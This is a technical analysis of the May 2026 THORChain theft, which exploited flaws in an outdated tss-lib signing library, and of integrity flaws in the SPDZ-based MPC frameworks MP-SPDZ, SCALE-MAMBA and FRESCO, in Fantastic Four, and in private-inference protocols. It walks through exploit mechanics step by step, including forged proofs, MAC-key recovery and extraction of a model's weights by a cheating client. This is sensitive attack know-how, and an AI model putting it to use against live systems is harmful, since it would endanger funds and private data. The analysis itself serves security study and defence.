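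## The THORChain theft of May 2026

In May 2026 THORChain was still signing with an old copy of Binance's tss-lib, almost three years after Binance began fixing the library's flaws. On 15 May a thief used three of those flaws to steal about $10.7 million.

THORChain explained the theft in three reports. The first, THORChain (2026), is a timeline published within a week. The second, THORChain (2026), came out in July and describes the attack in general terms. The third, which THORChain's security team wrote in August, gives the mathematics.

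### Two days as a validator

THORChain keeps the coins that people exchange through it in a few vaults. The key to each vault is split among validators, which are computers run by independent operators. In a vault with 18 validators, any 12 can sign. Anyone who deposits a large enough bond in THORChain's coin, RUNE, can run a validator. About every three days, the network rotates validators in and out and generates new vault keys.

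The thief spent weeks preparing. According to Rekt's *THORChain* (2026), the tracing firm Chainalysis followed the money back to late April, when the thief began moving funds through Monero, a coin designed to be hard to trace. On 1 May a new user called Dinosauruss joined THORChain's chat server for developers and asked how to get a validator into the network. THORChain presumes that this was the thief. The next rotation was late for unrelated reasons, so Dinosauruss had to wait until 13 May. The new validator had a bond of about 635,000 RUNE, and the network assigned it at random to one of five vaults. (Check Point's *Threat Intelligence News* (2026) says six, as did THORChain's first public statement.)

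In just over two days, this validator caused 864 signing attempts to fail. By 15 May the thief had the vault's entire private key and used it to move coins on ten blockchains, including nearly 41 bitcoin and 7.8 million dogecoin. THORChain first put the loss at $7.4 million and raised the figure to $10.7 million that evening, all of it from this one vault.

The vault's design required 12 validators to cooperate before any money moved. The thief controlled one.

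### A modulus that passed every check

Alice is again the dishonest signer, and Bob is any honest signer. As in the 2023 attacks on GG18 and GG20 wallets, Alice had to prepare a malformed Paillier modulus before the vault's key existed. Her modulus was the product of 17 small primes, from 65,537 to 65,657, and one large prime of 1,776 bits.

Alice's modulus passed all three checks in THORChain's software. It was exactly 2,048 bits long, none of the 168 primes below 1,000 divided it, and it passed 13 rounds of a proof designed to reject repeated prime factors.

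Alice's list starts with the first prime above 2¹⁶. THORChain points out that a check limited to the 16-bit primes of the 2023 attack would therefore have missed it. The product of any sixteen of her seventeen primes exceeds 2²⁵⁶, which is enough to recover a key share.

THORChain argues in its second report that nobody can quickly tell how many primes make up a large number, and that it "ran the tests it was capable of running". This defence would be fair if all the factors had been large, but Alice's small primes are all among the first 6,600 primes, and a computer can try dividing by that many in well under a second. According to mpcsec, BitGo's software rejects any modulus divisible by a prime up to 319,567, which would have caught every one of Alice's small primes.

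A longer list would not have solved the problem, because Alice could have chosen somewhat larger primes. Instead of working out the factors itself, THORChain could have asked Alice to prove that her modulus was sound, using the Pi-mod and Pi-fac proofs. Binance had added both to tss-lib in August 2023.

### A commitment of 1

To learn Bob's key share modulo one of her small primes p, Alice uses N/p as her input to MtA. This number has about 2,031 bits, while an honest input has about 256, so the range proof should expose it.

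The range proof includes a commitment to Alice's number, h₁ᵃ·h₂ᵗ mod Ñ, which THORChain calls Z. The commitment is supposed to ensure that the number in the proof matches the number in the ciphertext. Bob raises Z to the power of the challenge and multiplies the result into his equation. Alice sent Z = 1, which is still 1 when raised to any power, so the commitment had no effect. THORChain's software did not check whether Z was 1. Alice still had to search for a challenge that was a multiple of p. THORChain estimates that this took about 2¹⁷ hashes, or a second on a laptop, and she could do it before the signing session began.

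THORChain counts the missing check as a separate flaw and says the theft would have failed if the check had been in place. That is doubtful. Alice gets a commitment of 1 if she commits to 0 and also sets t, which should be random, to 0. If she commits to 0 with a random t, she gets h₂ᵗ, which is normally not 1. Her proof still passes, because she knows t and can answer for it as an honest prover would. Makriyannis and colleagues had already forged the proof in 2023 by committing to 0.

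A check that rejected 1 would therefore have stopped the message Alice sent, but she could have avoided the check with a small change to her code. As in 2023, the small prime makes the forgery possible.

### The proof that exposed the mask

The forged input alone would have been of little use to Alice, because THORChain's library still used the original, larger mask. In the earlier example, where N is 105 and Alice enters 35, a reply of 11 could come from a mask of 11, 46 or 81. Bob's share would then leave a remainder of 0, 2 or 1, respectively, when divided by 3.

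But Bob also sends a proof that he used proper numbers, and one of the answers in it is

e·β + v

where e is the challenge, which Alice knows, β is his mask, and v is a random number that is supposed to hide the mask. In THORChain's illustration, the challenge is 100 and the mask is 46. With a v of 35,000, the answer is 100 × 46 + 35,000 = 39,600. Dividing by 100 gives 396, which is no help to Alice. With a v of 350, the answer is 100 × 46 + 350 = 4,950, and dividing by 100 gives 49.5, which is close to the mask.

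Alice can work out what v would have to be for each possible mask:

| Possible mask | Remainder of Bob's share | v if the answer is 39,600 | v if the answer is 4,950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 38,500 | 3,850 |
| 46 | 2 | 35,000 | 350 |
| 81 | 1 | 31,500 | −3,150 |

If Bob draws v from a large range, all three values in the third column are plausible and Alice learns nothing. But if he always draws v from below 1,000, only 350 in the last column is possible, so the mask must be 46 and the remainder 2.

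At full size, the challenge has about 256 bits and the mask about 2,048, so their product has about 2,304. To hide the product properly, v should have been longer than it. THORChain's library drew v from a range of only about 2,048 bits, which made it about 256 bits shorter than the product.

When Alice divides Bob's answer by the challenge, v introduces an error of about 1,792 bits. The possible masks are much farther apart, at N/p, or about 2,031 bits, so she can pick out the right one practically every time. She needed about 17 bits of information about the mask and got about 256 from the proof.

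In the 2023 attacks, a mask of this size forced Alice to guess the remainders. In THORChain's library, Bob's proof revealed the mask, so she did not have to guess. Each session gave her a remainder from every validator she attacked.

### Why the thief made signing fail

A signing session in THORChain has seven rounds, and MtA takes place in the second. By the end of that round, Alice had Bob's reply and his proof, which was all she needed. She then deliberately made the third round fail. The other validators treated this as an ordinary fault and tried to sign the same transaction again, which let her run MtA again and get another set of remainders.

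Alice needed about sixteen remainders from each of eleven validators before the network replaced the key. In principle, she could have collected them in only about sixteen sessions with the same eleven co-signers, but the group of signers changes from one transaction to the next. THORChain signs thousands of transactions between rotations, so she would have had plenty of sessions even without the failures. The retries let her collect the remainders much faster.

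The attacker could probably have finished each session with a valid signature, as in the sixteen-signature attack of 2023. That would have been harder to notice, but it would have produced no retries.

It isn't clear why she caused 864 failures, about fifty times the minimum. Changes in the group of signers may explain some of them. She may also have attacked only a few co-signers at a time.

### Watching the money instead of the failures

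THORChain detected each signing failure and took a small part of the responsible validator's bond, a penalty the thief accepted. But validators often go offline or respond too late, and nobody was counting how many failures each one caused. The thief's validator was causing one about every four minutes. THORChain acknowledges that the validator's disproportionate share of the failures would have been a valuable early warning.

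THORChain's main automatic defence, the solvency checker, monitors vault balances. Before a validator helps sign a payment, its software calculates whether the payment would leave the vault with less than it should hold, and does not sign if so. Validators also continually compare what each vault holds on each blockchain with what it should hold. If more than 66 percent of them report a shortfall of over 1 percent on the same blockchain, trading on that blockchain stops automatically.

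The first check never ran, because the thief had the whole key and did not need anyone else to sign. The second check worked as designed, detecting the shortfall within minutes and stopping signing and trading on six blockchains within about 52 minutes of the theft. Validators' operators then halted the rest of the network by hand, but the money was already gone.

An alarm based on failures would have needed a low limit. A limit of 50 failures per validator would have stopped this thief, but not one who needed only 16 sessions. Excluding a validator from the retry whenever it causes a failure might work better. GG20 can identify the validator responsible, and THORChain considered this ability important enough to delay its long-planned switch to DKLS, because standard DKLS software lacked it. In November 2025 THORChain hired Silence Laboratories to build a version of DKLS with this ability,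 due in the first half of 2026. It kept using GG20 in the meantime.

### Was the attack new?

THORChain calls the attack a zero-day, which it defines as a vulnerability unknown to defenders until someone exploits it, "with zero days to prepare a fix". By its own account, however, Binance had fixed two of the three flaws in version 2.0.0 of tss-lib in August 2023 and the third in version 3.0.0 in 2024. THORChain was running version 0.1.6 of its own copy of tss-lib, which had none of these fixes.

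Security researcher Taylor Monahan, quoted by Rekt, said the library was about three years and at least two major security releases behind. QuillAudits' *THORChain $10.7M GG20 TSS Exploit (Explained)* (2026) also calls the flaw "years-unpatched".

THORChain's answer that the combination was new is only partly right. It says that each flaw looked minor by itself, and that before the theft nobody had described how the two proof flaws could make the malformed modulus so dangerous. But researchers had already combined a malformed modulus with a forged range proof. In Fireblocks' *GG18 and GG20 Paillier Key Vulnerability Technical Report*, published in August 2023, the attacker enters N/p and then "cheats in the ZKP" (zero-knowledge proof) to make it look harmless. Even the short public description of the vulnerability, which Arawa's *CVE-2023-33241* reproduces, mentions both a malicious Paillier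 key and "cheating in the range proof".

The third step, using Bob's proof to work out a full-size mask, does seem to be new. THORChain says it appeared in no earlier advisory, audit or paper, and the critics quoted by Rekt don't cite one.

THORChain also says that no published attack worked against its version. Its security team checked BitForge and TSSHOCK again in late 2025 and concluded that neither applied. THORChain estimates that an attacker using BitForge would have about a 1 in 131,000 chance of learning anything from a session.

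If anything, this overstates the danger from the published attack. With the larger mask, Alice has to guess two remainders correctly in the same session. The smallest primes that THORChain's checks allowed were just above 1,000, so her chance would have been about one in a million. She would have needed more than 25 million failed sessions to recover one validator's share. At the thief's rate of failures in May 2026, this would have taken well over a century. The vault's key was supposed to last three days, so THORChain was right that this attack was impractical.

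But that conclusion assumed that the mask stayed hidden, and in THORChain's library it didn't. Binance's advisory for tss-lib, which appears in GitLab's *GMS-2023-2159* (2023), had warned that an attacker could steal key shares in as few as sixteen signing attempts. According to Fireblocks' analysis, that figure applied only to libraries with the smaller mask, so THORChain had reason to think it didn't apply to its own. The figure turned out to be about right for THORChain too, and a less expert team that simply accepted the advisory and upgraded would have been safe.

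THORChain also argues that changing cryptographic code is risky and takes a lot of work, especially when the team plans to replace the whole protocol. This concern has some merit, since BitGo's repairs had bugs of their own. But the fixes had been available long enough to test carefully.

Auditors gave no earlier warning, but this is weak evidence that the flaw was hard to find, because Rekt found no documented audit of THORChain's signing library after 2021. Outsiders also worked out much of the attack quickly. Before anyone had confirmed the cause, AMBCrypto reported a possible scenario from security researcher Charles Guillemet in which a validator joins a vault, exploits malformed proofs and reconstructs the key offline. He cautioned that the flaw might be known or new. The day after the theft, a developer known as banteg showed that version 0.1.6 accepted a modulus whose factors the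 attacker knew. According to Rekt, banteg's tests also supported the conclusion that signing with such a modulus could leak remainders of the other validators' shares.

THORChain's security team found it harder to reproduce the full attack. The team used the most advanced AI models available, already had the compromised key shares, and knew where to look. Even so, two expert cryptographers had to work around the clock with the models to produce a working demonstration. THORChain presents this as evidence that the attack took expertise and that nobody could have produced it with a simple prompt.

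The experience suggests that the full combination wasn't obvious, but THORChain doesn't name the models or say how long the work took. A test from mid-2026 is also weak evidence of what later models can do, and it doesn't show whether the thief used AI. THORChain had already suspended its rewards for bug reports on 31 March, six weeks before the theft, because poor AI-generated reports were taking up too much of the security team's time.

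### The repair

THORChain's patched library makes each validator prove with Pi-mod and Pi-fac that its modulus is sound. It rejects a commitment of 1, along with several other values that would make parts of the range proof meaningless. It also changes the sizes of both random numbers that Bob uses:

| | Version 0.1.6 | Patched version |
|---|---|---|
| Mask (β) | About 2,048 bits | About 1,280 bits |
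| Challenge times mask (e·β) | About 2,304 bits | About 1,536 bits |
| Random number hiding the product (v) | About 2,048 bits | About 1,792 bits |

The new v is shorter than the old one, but the mask has shrunk by much more, so v is now about 256 bits longer than the product it hides. Bob's proof therefore no longer exposes the mask.

Without the modulus proofs, this change would have helped Alice. Because a 1,280-bit mask is far smaller than N/p, she could have read the remainder from Bob's reply without any information from his proof.

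This is the sixteen-signature attack from 2023. Rejecting a commitment of 1 wouldn't prevent it, because Alice could use h₂ᵗ instead. A wallet that fixed the two proof flaws but still accepted malformed moduli would therefore be open to an attack for which Fireblocks had published working code.

THORChain says that fixing any one of the three flaws would have broken this chain of exploits. That may be true of the exact messages the thief sent, but only the modulus proofs remove the weakness that both this theft and the 2023 attacks depend on. With those proofs in place, Alice has no small prime p to use, and the range proof limits her input to about 768 bits. The product of her input and Bob's 256-bit secret is then at most 1,024 bits, and a 1,280-bit mask hides it well.

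The order of the repairs also matters. Validators exchange moduli and prove them sound when they generate a vault's key, so a software update doesn't automatically check the moduli in existing vaults. If one of those vaults contained another malformed modulus, switching to the smaller mask would expose the vault to the faster attack. After every validator had upgraded, THORChain ran what it calls a coordinated verification process across all vaults before it allowed normal signing and transfers to resume.

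THORChain is also adding a monitor that tracks signing failures for each validator. It is considering setting a minimum age for wallets that operate validators and starting new validators with smaller vaults. Both measures would slow an attacker and give others more time to find and fix flaws. THORChain already requires a bond worth hundreds of thousands of dollars for each validator, and its working theory is that the thief lacked the capital to attack more than one vault.

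A more ambitious proposal would give each vault two keys that use different kinds of cryptography and require a signature from both. THORChain's coins on Solana were never at risk in the theft. Solana uses EdDSA, a signature scheme that doesn't need Paillier encryption. If every vault had also required an EdDSA signature, the thief could not have moved the money even with the whole ECDSA key.

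## Integrity checks in general-purpose MPC frameworks

Wallets use secure computation for one task, producing signatures. General-purpose MPC frameworks can run almost any program on secret data, including programs that train a machine-learning model or apply one to someone's input. The developer writes the program much as usual, and the framework turns it into additions and multiplications of secret numbers. Model weights are secret inputs to such a program, so a flaw that exposes inputs can also expose weights.

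*Rushing at SPDZ* (Kyster, Nielsen and colleagues, 2025) examines three open-source frameworks that implement SPDZ: MP-SPDZ, SCALE-MAMBA and FRESCO. SPDZ is a 2012 protocol meant to withstand malicious parties even if only one party is honest. MP-SPDZ and SCALE-MAMBA both descend from an earlier program, SPDZ-2, while FRESCO is a separate project written in Java. The paper reports a new attack that works on two of the frameworks and further problems in all three.

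### Research tools or production systems

The evidence of use in machine learning is clearest for MP-SPDZ. *A Survey On Secure Machine Learning* (2025) reports its use in encrypted inference and in federated learning, where several owners train a model without pooling their data, but doesn't name a deployment. *Security Fixes*, the project's list of past flaws, gives more concrete evidence. It describes a caching bug that set every 64th random bit to zero, which the developers discovered only when it caused problems in initialising machine-learning models.

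Keller's *MP-SPDZ* describes a framework with 30 protocol variants that share one programming interface. This makes it convenient for research, because a researcher can write a program once and compare the overhead of semi-honest and malicious security. There is less evidence that people have used SCALE-MAMBA and FRESCO for machine learning, although both can do the arithmetic a model needs.

It is harder to say whether anyone runs these frameworks in production. Kyster and colleagues describe open-source implementations as early-stage, with "no production-ready code". *Is MPC Secure?*, some of whose authors work for the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, says that companies widely apply MPC protocols, including for machine learning. Both can be right, since a company can write its own implementation of a published protocol. But neither claim shows that a business protects valuable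 weights with one of these three frameworks.

### How SPDZ detects a wrong number

SPDZ splits each secret number into random shares that add up to it modulo a prime, here 101. Suppose the secret is 5, Alice's share is 60 and Bob's is 46. The shares add up to 106, which is 5 modulo 101, but neither share alone reveals anything about the secret. To open the number, both parties publish their shares. If Alice is malicious and publishes 61, Bob gets 6 and can't tell from the shares that anything is wrong.

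The protocol therefore gives every secret number a message authentication code (MAC), a tag that exposes changes to the number. The tag is the number multiplied by a secret key. Nobody knows the key or the tag, because the parties hold both as shares. In this example, the MAC key is 37, of which Alice holds 20 and Bob 17. The tag is 37 · 5 = 185, or 84 modulo 101, of which Alice holds 30 and Bob 54.

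To check an opened value, each party multiplies it by their share of the key and subtracts their share of the tag. The results should add up to 0.

| | Alice is honest | Alice adds 1 to her share |
|---|---|---|
| Opened value | 5 | 6 |
| Alice's result: value × 20 − 30 | 70 | 90 |
| Bob's result: value × 17 − 54 | 31 | 48 |
| Sum modulo 101 | 0 | 37 |

The sum always equals the MAC key times the error in the opened value. Alice could hide her error of 1 by reporting 53 instead of 90, because 53 + 48 is 101. But to get 53 she would have to subtract the key from 90, and she doesn't know the key. In this toy example she has a 1 in 101 chance of guessing it, but with a 128-bit prime the chance is about 1 in 2¹²⁸.

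Alice also must not see Bob's 48 before she answers, or she could send whatever number brings the sum to 0. Each party therefore first commits to its result by hashing it together with some random bytes and sending the hash. They reveal the results only after both hashes have arrived.

Parties can add shared numbers without exchanging messages, but to multiply x by y they use a triple, three random shared numbers a, b and c with c = a·b, which they prepare in advance. They open u = x − a and v = y − b, which reveal nothing about x and y because a and b are random. Then

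x·y = c + u·b + v·a + u·v

and each party can compute a share of the right-hand side. For example, if x is 0, y is 7 and the triple is 3, 4 and 12, then u is −3 and v is 3. The formula gives 12 − 12 + 9 − 9 = 0.

A large program opens many of these differences, and checking each one separately would be slow. The parties therefore keep computing and later check many opened values together. They multiply each value by a random coefficient, add up the results and run the MAC check on the total. They must do this before opening the program's final result, so that if someone has cheated, they abort and nobody sees a result computed from wrong numbers.

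The check shows only that nobody changed a number after it received its tag. As *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) puts it, "a valid MAC on a wrong triple does not make it correct". If the triple above had been 3, 4 and 13, the product would have come out as 1 and every tag would have been valid. The parties must therefore also test the triples, usually by using up some to check others.

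One way to make triples uses encryption and zero-knowledge proofs. MP-SPDZ's implementation of this method had a problem also found in the wallets. Sebastian Hasler pointed out that its default security margin was too small for proofs without a live verifier. A common margin gives a cheater a 1 in 2⁴⁰ chance of success, which is too high when the cheater can retry unnoticed.

### How a failed check reveals the MAC key

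When Alice is honest, she learns nothing new from Bob's result. She has 70 and knows the sum should be 0, so she can already work out that he has 31. When she cheats, she adds his 48 to her own 90 and gets 138, which is 37 modulo 101, the MAC key. If her error had been 2, she would have got 74 and halved it to get the key.

In a program that does one thing at a time, she learns the key only after committing to 90, so the check fails and the computation stops. But training and inference involve a lot of arithmetic, which a framework can speed up by dividing the work among threads, parts of a program that run at the same time. In MP-SPDZ and SCALE-MAMBA, all threads used the same MAC key and could run their checks simultaneously.

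Alice can then sacrifice one thread to cheat in another. In the first thread, she adds an error, commits to her result and waits for Bob to reveal his, which gives her the key. If she delays revealing her own result, Bob's first thread keeps waiting while his second carries on.

Suppose the second thread is opening the number 8, which Alice and Bob hold as shares 50 and 59. Its tag is 37 · 8, or 94 modulo 101, which they hold as shares 70 and 24. Alice publishes 52 instead of 50, so the opened value is 10. Bob's result in the check is 10 · 17 − 24 = 146, or 45 modulo 101. Alice's would be 10 · 20 − 70 = 130, or 29 modulo 101. From 29 she subtracts the key times her error, 37 · 2 = 74, and commits to the result, which is 56 modulo 101. Since 56 + 45 = 101, or 0 modulo 101, the check passes and Bob accepts the wrong number.

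Kyster and colleagues report that the attack compromises the correctness of the output and, in some cases, the privacy of the inputs. The earlier multiplication example shows how an incorrect product can reveal an input. There, x was 0 and y was 7, so the product was 0 and revealed nothing about y. If Alice changes u from −3 to −2, the formula gives 12 − 8 + 9 − 6 = 7, because adding 1 to u adds y to the product. If the program shows Alice a result that depends on this product, she may learn a secret that the correct result would have hidden.

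Neural networks contain many products of this kind. For example, a secure program can compute ReLU, a common step that replaces negative numbers with 0, by multiplying each number by a secret 0 or 1. Whether Alice learns anything depends on which results she sees, which is presumably why the attack exposes inputs only in some cases.

The attack is consistent with SPDZ's security proof. As mpcsec explains, the proof allows SPDZ to run concurrently with independent protocols, but two threads that share a MAC key are not independent. FRESCO avoids the problem by using a single thread for each session. The limitation is easy to overlook, although some newer work states it openly. For example, *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* says that its guarantee covers sequential but not concurrent execution.

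In MP-SPDZ, one thread could previously use an unchecked number from another. The developers changed the framework so that threads coordinate their checks, and while one thread is opening its results, the others wait. In any program with several threads, the framework now also runs a MAC check before and after it opens secret values.

In an earlier version of MP-SPDZ, a thread signalled that it had finished as soon as the other parties' results arrived, before it had compared them with their commitments, so another thread could continue before the comparison was done. The developers fixed this by moving one line of code below the comparison. They also credit Tadas Majorovas with reporting a related race condition, a bug that depends on which thread reaches a step first.

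### Keeping a key after a failed check

MP-SPDZ also kept the MAC key after a failed check. It could save key shares in a file and reload them on the next run, so an attacker didn't need a second thread. Alice could make a check fail, learn the key, and wait for the parties to restart with the same key.

According to the project's list, parties should not reuse a MAC key after a check fails, and the software now removes the key. The list doesn't describe an attack that recovers anyone's inputs. The flaw broke the assumption that the attacker doesn't know the key, so the consequences would be the same as in the attack on threads.

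Lindell17 wallets that kept signing after an invalid signature had a similar flaw. But a wallet can't simply delete its key, because the key controls the coins. The parties can replace a MAC key because it protects only the computation, though they then have to repeat part of the setup and discard any triples they have already prepared, which carry tags made with the old key.

Reusing a key safely also requires each party to keep the same share of it. Sela Navot found that MP-SPDZ did not enforce this. The framework repeated part of the key's setup for every run, and in some protocols for every thread, so a malicious party could enter a different share each time. According to the MP-SPDZ project, this allowed selective failure attacks like the one on Lindell17 wallets. The parties now do this setup once for each new key and store the result, which makes it even more important to delete the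 key after a failed check.

### Copying a commitment in FRESCO

FRESCO created its commitments by hashing a value and some random bytes, with nothing to identify the sender. Alice could therefore wait for Bob's commitment and send it as her own, then repeat his value and random bytes when he revealed them.

In a MAC check between two parties, this makes the sum twice Bob's result. Whether it comes to 0 depends on the number system:

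| Arithmetic | Bob's result added to itself | When the sum is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Binary field, where addition is XOR | Always 0 | Always |
| Modulo an odd prime, such as 101 | 48 + 48 = 96 | Only if Bob's result is 0 |
| Modulo a power of two, such as 16 | 8 + 8 = 0, but 5 + 5 = 10 | Only if Bob's result is 0 or half the modulus |

In a binary field, Alice could pass the check with any wrong value by copying Bob's result. mpcsec's guide uses this case to explain the flaw, but FRESCO doesn't implement SPDZ over binary fields. Modulo a prime, copying Bob's result would almost always make the check fail, even for a correct value. Modulo 2⁶⁴, a random result added to itself gives zero with a probability of only 1 in 2⁶³.

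The flaw mattered in FRESCO because the parties used the same commitments to agree on random coefficients for the batch check. Each party commits to a random seed and then reveals it, and the parties XOR the seeds together. If Alice copies Bob's seed, the two seeds cancel, regardless of the arithmetic used in the rest of the program. With only two parties, the combined seed is then always zero, so Alice knows the coefficients before the computation begins.

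Alice can then choose errors that the check will miss. Suppose two opened values will get the coefficients 3 and 5. She adds 5 to the first value and subtracts 3 from the second. The combined error is 3 · 5 − 5 · 3 = 0, so the check passes although both values are wrong.

In February 2025 FRESCO's developers added the sender's identity to the hash, so a copied commitment no longer opens correctly. The flaw let a malicious party get wrong values past the MAC check, which is more serious than a gap in a proof. mpcsec does not describe anyone using it to recover inputs or weights. However, a party that can change intermediate values may be able to cause a leak by doing so, as in the multiplication example.

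Arithmetic modulo a power of two also led to a mistake in SPDZ2k, a version of SPDZ designed for it. As with GG18, the mistake was in the paper. Daniel Escudero found that the original protocol checked only the bits that hold the data, so an error could disappear when the parties multiplied it by the key. Modulo 16, for instance, 8 times any even number is 0, so if Alice introduced an error of 8, the check would miss it whenever the key was even, which is half the time. SPDZ2k adds extra bits to prevent this, and the check has to cover them as well.

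### Random numbers that were mostly zero

MP-SPDZ includes a protocol called Tinier for computing with single bits. To enter a secret bit, a party hides it by XORing it with a random bit. The code that produced random bits for Tinier wrote them one byte at a time but randomised only one bit in each byte and left the other seven at 0.

XOR with 0 leaves a bit unchanged, so if a party hides the byte 10110100 with the mask 00000001, it publishes 10110101, and anyone who knows about the bug can read seven of the eight bits. The test that uses up some triples to check others also used these predictable bits, although it needs bits that an attacker cannot guess.

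This bug put inputs at direct risk, since only the masks hide them. An attacker could predict seven bits in eight, which is far from the randomness the security argument requires. This finding does not demonstrate that anyone read a real input or a model's weights.

Other MP-SPDZ bugs also replaced secret random numbers with zeros. In one, a missing initialisation left every party's share of the MAC key at 0 for binary computations. Multiplying the key by any error then gives 0, so the check accepts everything. Ordinary tests don't reveal this problem, just as they don't reveal the proofs missing from wallets. The bug that disturbed the machine-learning models was unusual because users could see its effects.

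### Delayed checks in the four-party protocol

MP-SPDZ also implements Fantastic Four, a four-party protocol that tolerates one malicious party and does not use MACs. Each secret is the sum of four shares, and each party holds all but one of them, with a different share missing for each party. Two parties can compute each message in a multiplication, so one sends the message and the other sends its hash. Since at most one of them is malicious, the receiver will detect a wrong message.

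To save communication, the parties continue computing and later send one hash that covers many messages, instead of a hash for each message. *When Trying to Catch Cheaters Breaks the MPC* (Brüggemann and Schneider, 2026) showed that this delay lets a malicious party learn another party's secret.

Suppose a program multiplies two numbers and then multiplies the product by Dave's secret, 25. The four shares of 25 are 9, 3, 12 and 1, and Alice holds all but the 9.

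1. In the first multiplication, Alice sends Bob a number that is 1 too large. His share of the product is now 1 too large as well, but he hasn't yet received the hash that would show it.
2. In the second multiplication, Bob multiplies this share by the 9 that Alice lacks. The message he has to send her should be 40, but because of her error it is 40 + 9 = 49.
3. When the parties finally run the check, Carol sends Alice a hash of the correct message, 40.
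4. Alice subtracts 0, 1, 2 and so on from 49 and hashes each result. The hash matches when she subtracts 9. She adds the other three shares and gets 25.

If Bob had checked Alice's message immediately, he would have stopped before sending the 49. Brüggemann and Schneider wrote a small working attack on MP-SPDZ 0.4.2 in which a malicious party tests a guess about the share it lacks. Their attack is the clearest demonstration in this section that a malicious party can learn another party's secret.

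Alice can easily search through every possible share if the program uses 32-bit numbers. With larger numbers, she can still test guesses about the secret itself, which may come from a much smaller range. For example, a 16-bit weight has only 65,536 possible values.

She couldn't easily take a whole model this way. One hash covers many messages, so if she interferes with two 16-bit values under the same hash, she has to guess both at once, which can take four billion attempts. A single run would probably give her only a few numbers, and the other parties would notice that someone had cheated. A few numbers could be enough to expose a person's medical data, but a large model has billions of weights. The attack is simplest when the altered product goes into only one later multiplication, so some values are easier to reach than others.

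MP-SPDZ lists this as a selective failure attack, but Brüggemann and Schneider reject the label because the protocol aborts whatever the secret is, and the secret leaks through the contents of the messages. Stopping permanently after the first failure would therefore not have protected Dave's number.

The flaw came from the published protocol. Brüggemann and Schneider found the same weakness in two related protocols, Trident and Quad. In each case, the paper described the delayed check but proved security for a version without the delay. Later designers reused the idea. Two other systems, HPMPC and the data-analysis system Orq, also implemented vulnerable protocols. The maintainers of all three affected systems addressed the problem before Brüggemann and Schneider published the attack.

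One remedy is to check after every layer of multiplications, before any result feeds into another multiplication. This is safe, but slow for programs with many layers, such as deep neural networks. Hiding the hashes from Alice and telling her only which comparisons failed would not be enough, because that can still reveal whether the share she lacks is 0.

Brüggemann and Schneider instead have the parties compare all the hashes inside a small secure computation that reveals only whether they all match. If anyone has cheated, at least one pair is certain to differ, so the result is always "no" and the cheater learns nothing from it. The size of this computation doesn't depend on the size of the main program, so it adds negligible overhead to a large program.

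This repair works if the parties can accept an abort. Fantastic Four also has a version that is supposed to finish even when a party cheats. If a receiver reports that a message doesn't match its hash, the protocol assumes that the receiver or one of the two senders is lying. The fourth party must then be honest, so the others give it their shares and it finishes the computation alone.

That reasoning fails with delayed checks. Bob sent Alice a wrong number although he had followed the protocol, and the same kind of error can cause a mismatch between three honest parties. The fourth party is then the cheater, and under the protocol the others would give it their shares. Brüggemann and Schneider suggest that after a failed check, the parties go back through the computation one layer at a time until they find the first mismatch, which only the cheater can have caused. They leave a formal proof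 to future work.

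## Private inference when a client breaks the protocol

SPDZ and Fantastic Four are meant to withstand malicious parties, but most protocols built specifically for private inference are not. In private inference, a server runs its model on a client's input without revealing the weights to the client or learning the input. To keep this fast, designers usually assume that both sides are semi-honest. *Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) showed that a client who breaks the protocol can take the model's weights.

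According to the slides for the *Muse* talk, it is risky to assume that clients will follow the protocol, because a service has one server but many clients, who have different incentives and can easily stay anonymous. *RobPI* (Xue, Zheng and Lou, 2026) adds that a cloud provider strictly controls access to its machines and would face severe public consequences if it cheated. BitGo took a similar risk with its wallet when it let anyone with a free account join a signing protocol that had no zero-knowledge proofs.

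### How client and server share a layer

A neural network alternates between linear and nonlinear layers. In a linear layer, each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a constant called a bias. A nonlinear layer then changes each result separately, often with ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. *SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022) describes how a typical two-party protocol computes these layers, with Alice as the client and Bob as the server.

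1. Alice encrypts her input under her own key and sends it to Bob. Like Paillier, the encryption allows arithmetic on ciphertexts.
2. Bob applies his weights and biases to the ciphertext, subtracts a random mask from each result, and sends the masked results back.
3. Alice decrypts them. For each neuron, she now holds the value minus the mask, and Bob holds the mask. Their shares add up to the value, which neither of them knows.
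4. They run a small secure computation that takes both shares, applies ReLU, and gives each of them a new share of the result.
5. Alice encrypts her new shares and sends them to Bob, who adds his own under encryption and starts the next layer.

After the last layer, Bob sends Alice his share of the output and she adds her own to get the prediction.

This division of labour is efficient because encrypted arithmetic works well for multiplication and addition but poorly for the comparison in ReLU. It also requires Alice to take part in every layer. In step 4 she should enter the number she has just decrypted, but Bob can't tell whether she does, because any share looks random to him. If she adds 100 to her share, the neuron's value rises by 100. She can do the same to her new share in step 5.

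### Switching neurons on and off

Suppose Bob's network takes a single number x and has two neurons:

- The first computes 3x − 4.
- The second computes −2x + 5.
- The output is 2 · ReLU(first) + 7 · ReLU(second) + 1.

Alice knows the network's structure but not these seven numbers. If she honestly enters x = 1, the neurons have the values −1 and 3. ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the output, 7 · 3 + 1 = 22, depends only on the second neuron.

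Now she enters x = 1 again but cheats. Bob's mask for the first neuron is 40, so her share of its value is −41. She adds 100 and enters 59 instead. The neuron's value is now 59 + 40 = 99, which ReLU leaves unchanged. She then subtracts 100 from her new share, which returns the value to −1. This way, the neuron passes on its value even when it is negative.

She switches the second neuron off by subtracting 100 from her share of its value before ReLU. The value drops from 3 to −97, and ReLU turns that into 0. The output is then 2 · (−1) + 1 = −1, which depends only on the first neuron.

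Alice can also add a number of her choice to a neuron's result after switching it off. Four queries then give her the final bias and everything about the first neuron:

| First neuron | Second neuron | x | Output | What Alice learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Any | 1 | The final bias is 1 |
| Off, then 1 added | Off | Any | 3 | The output weight is 3 − 1 = 2 |
| On | Off | 0 | −7 | The neuron's bias is (−7 − 1) / 2 = −4 |
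| On | Off | 1 | −1 | Weight plus bias is (−1 − 1) / 2 = −1, so the weight is 3 |

Three similar queries for the second neuron return 8, 36 and 22, from which she works out that its output weight is 7, its bias is 5 and its input weight is −2. She has recovered seven numbers with seven queries.

### Comparison with extraction from ordinary outputs

Lehmkuhl and colleagues used the first of these tricks. Their client shifts its shares so that every value going into a ReLU is positive, then removes the shift. This removes the network's nonlinear steps, leaving a system of linear equations that the client can solve after enough queries. According to their slides, the attack applies to protocols that split values into additive shares, including Delphi, Gazelle, MiniONN, SecureML and CrypTFlow2.

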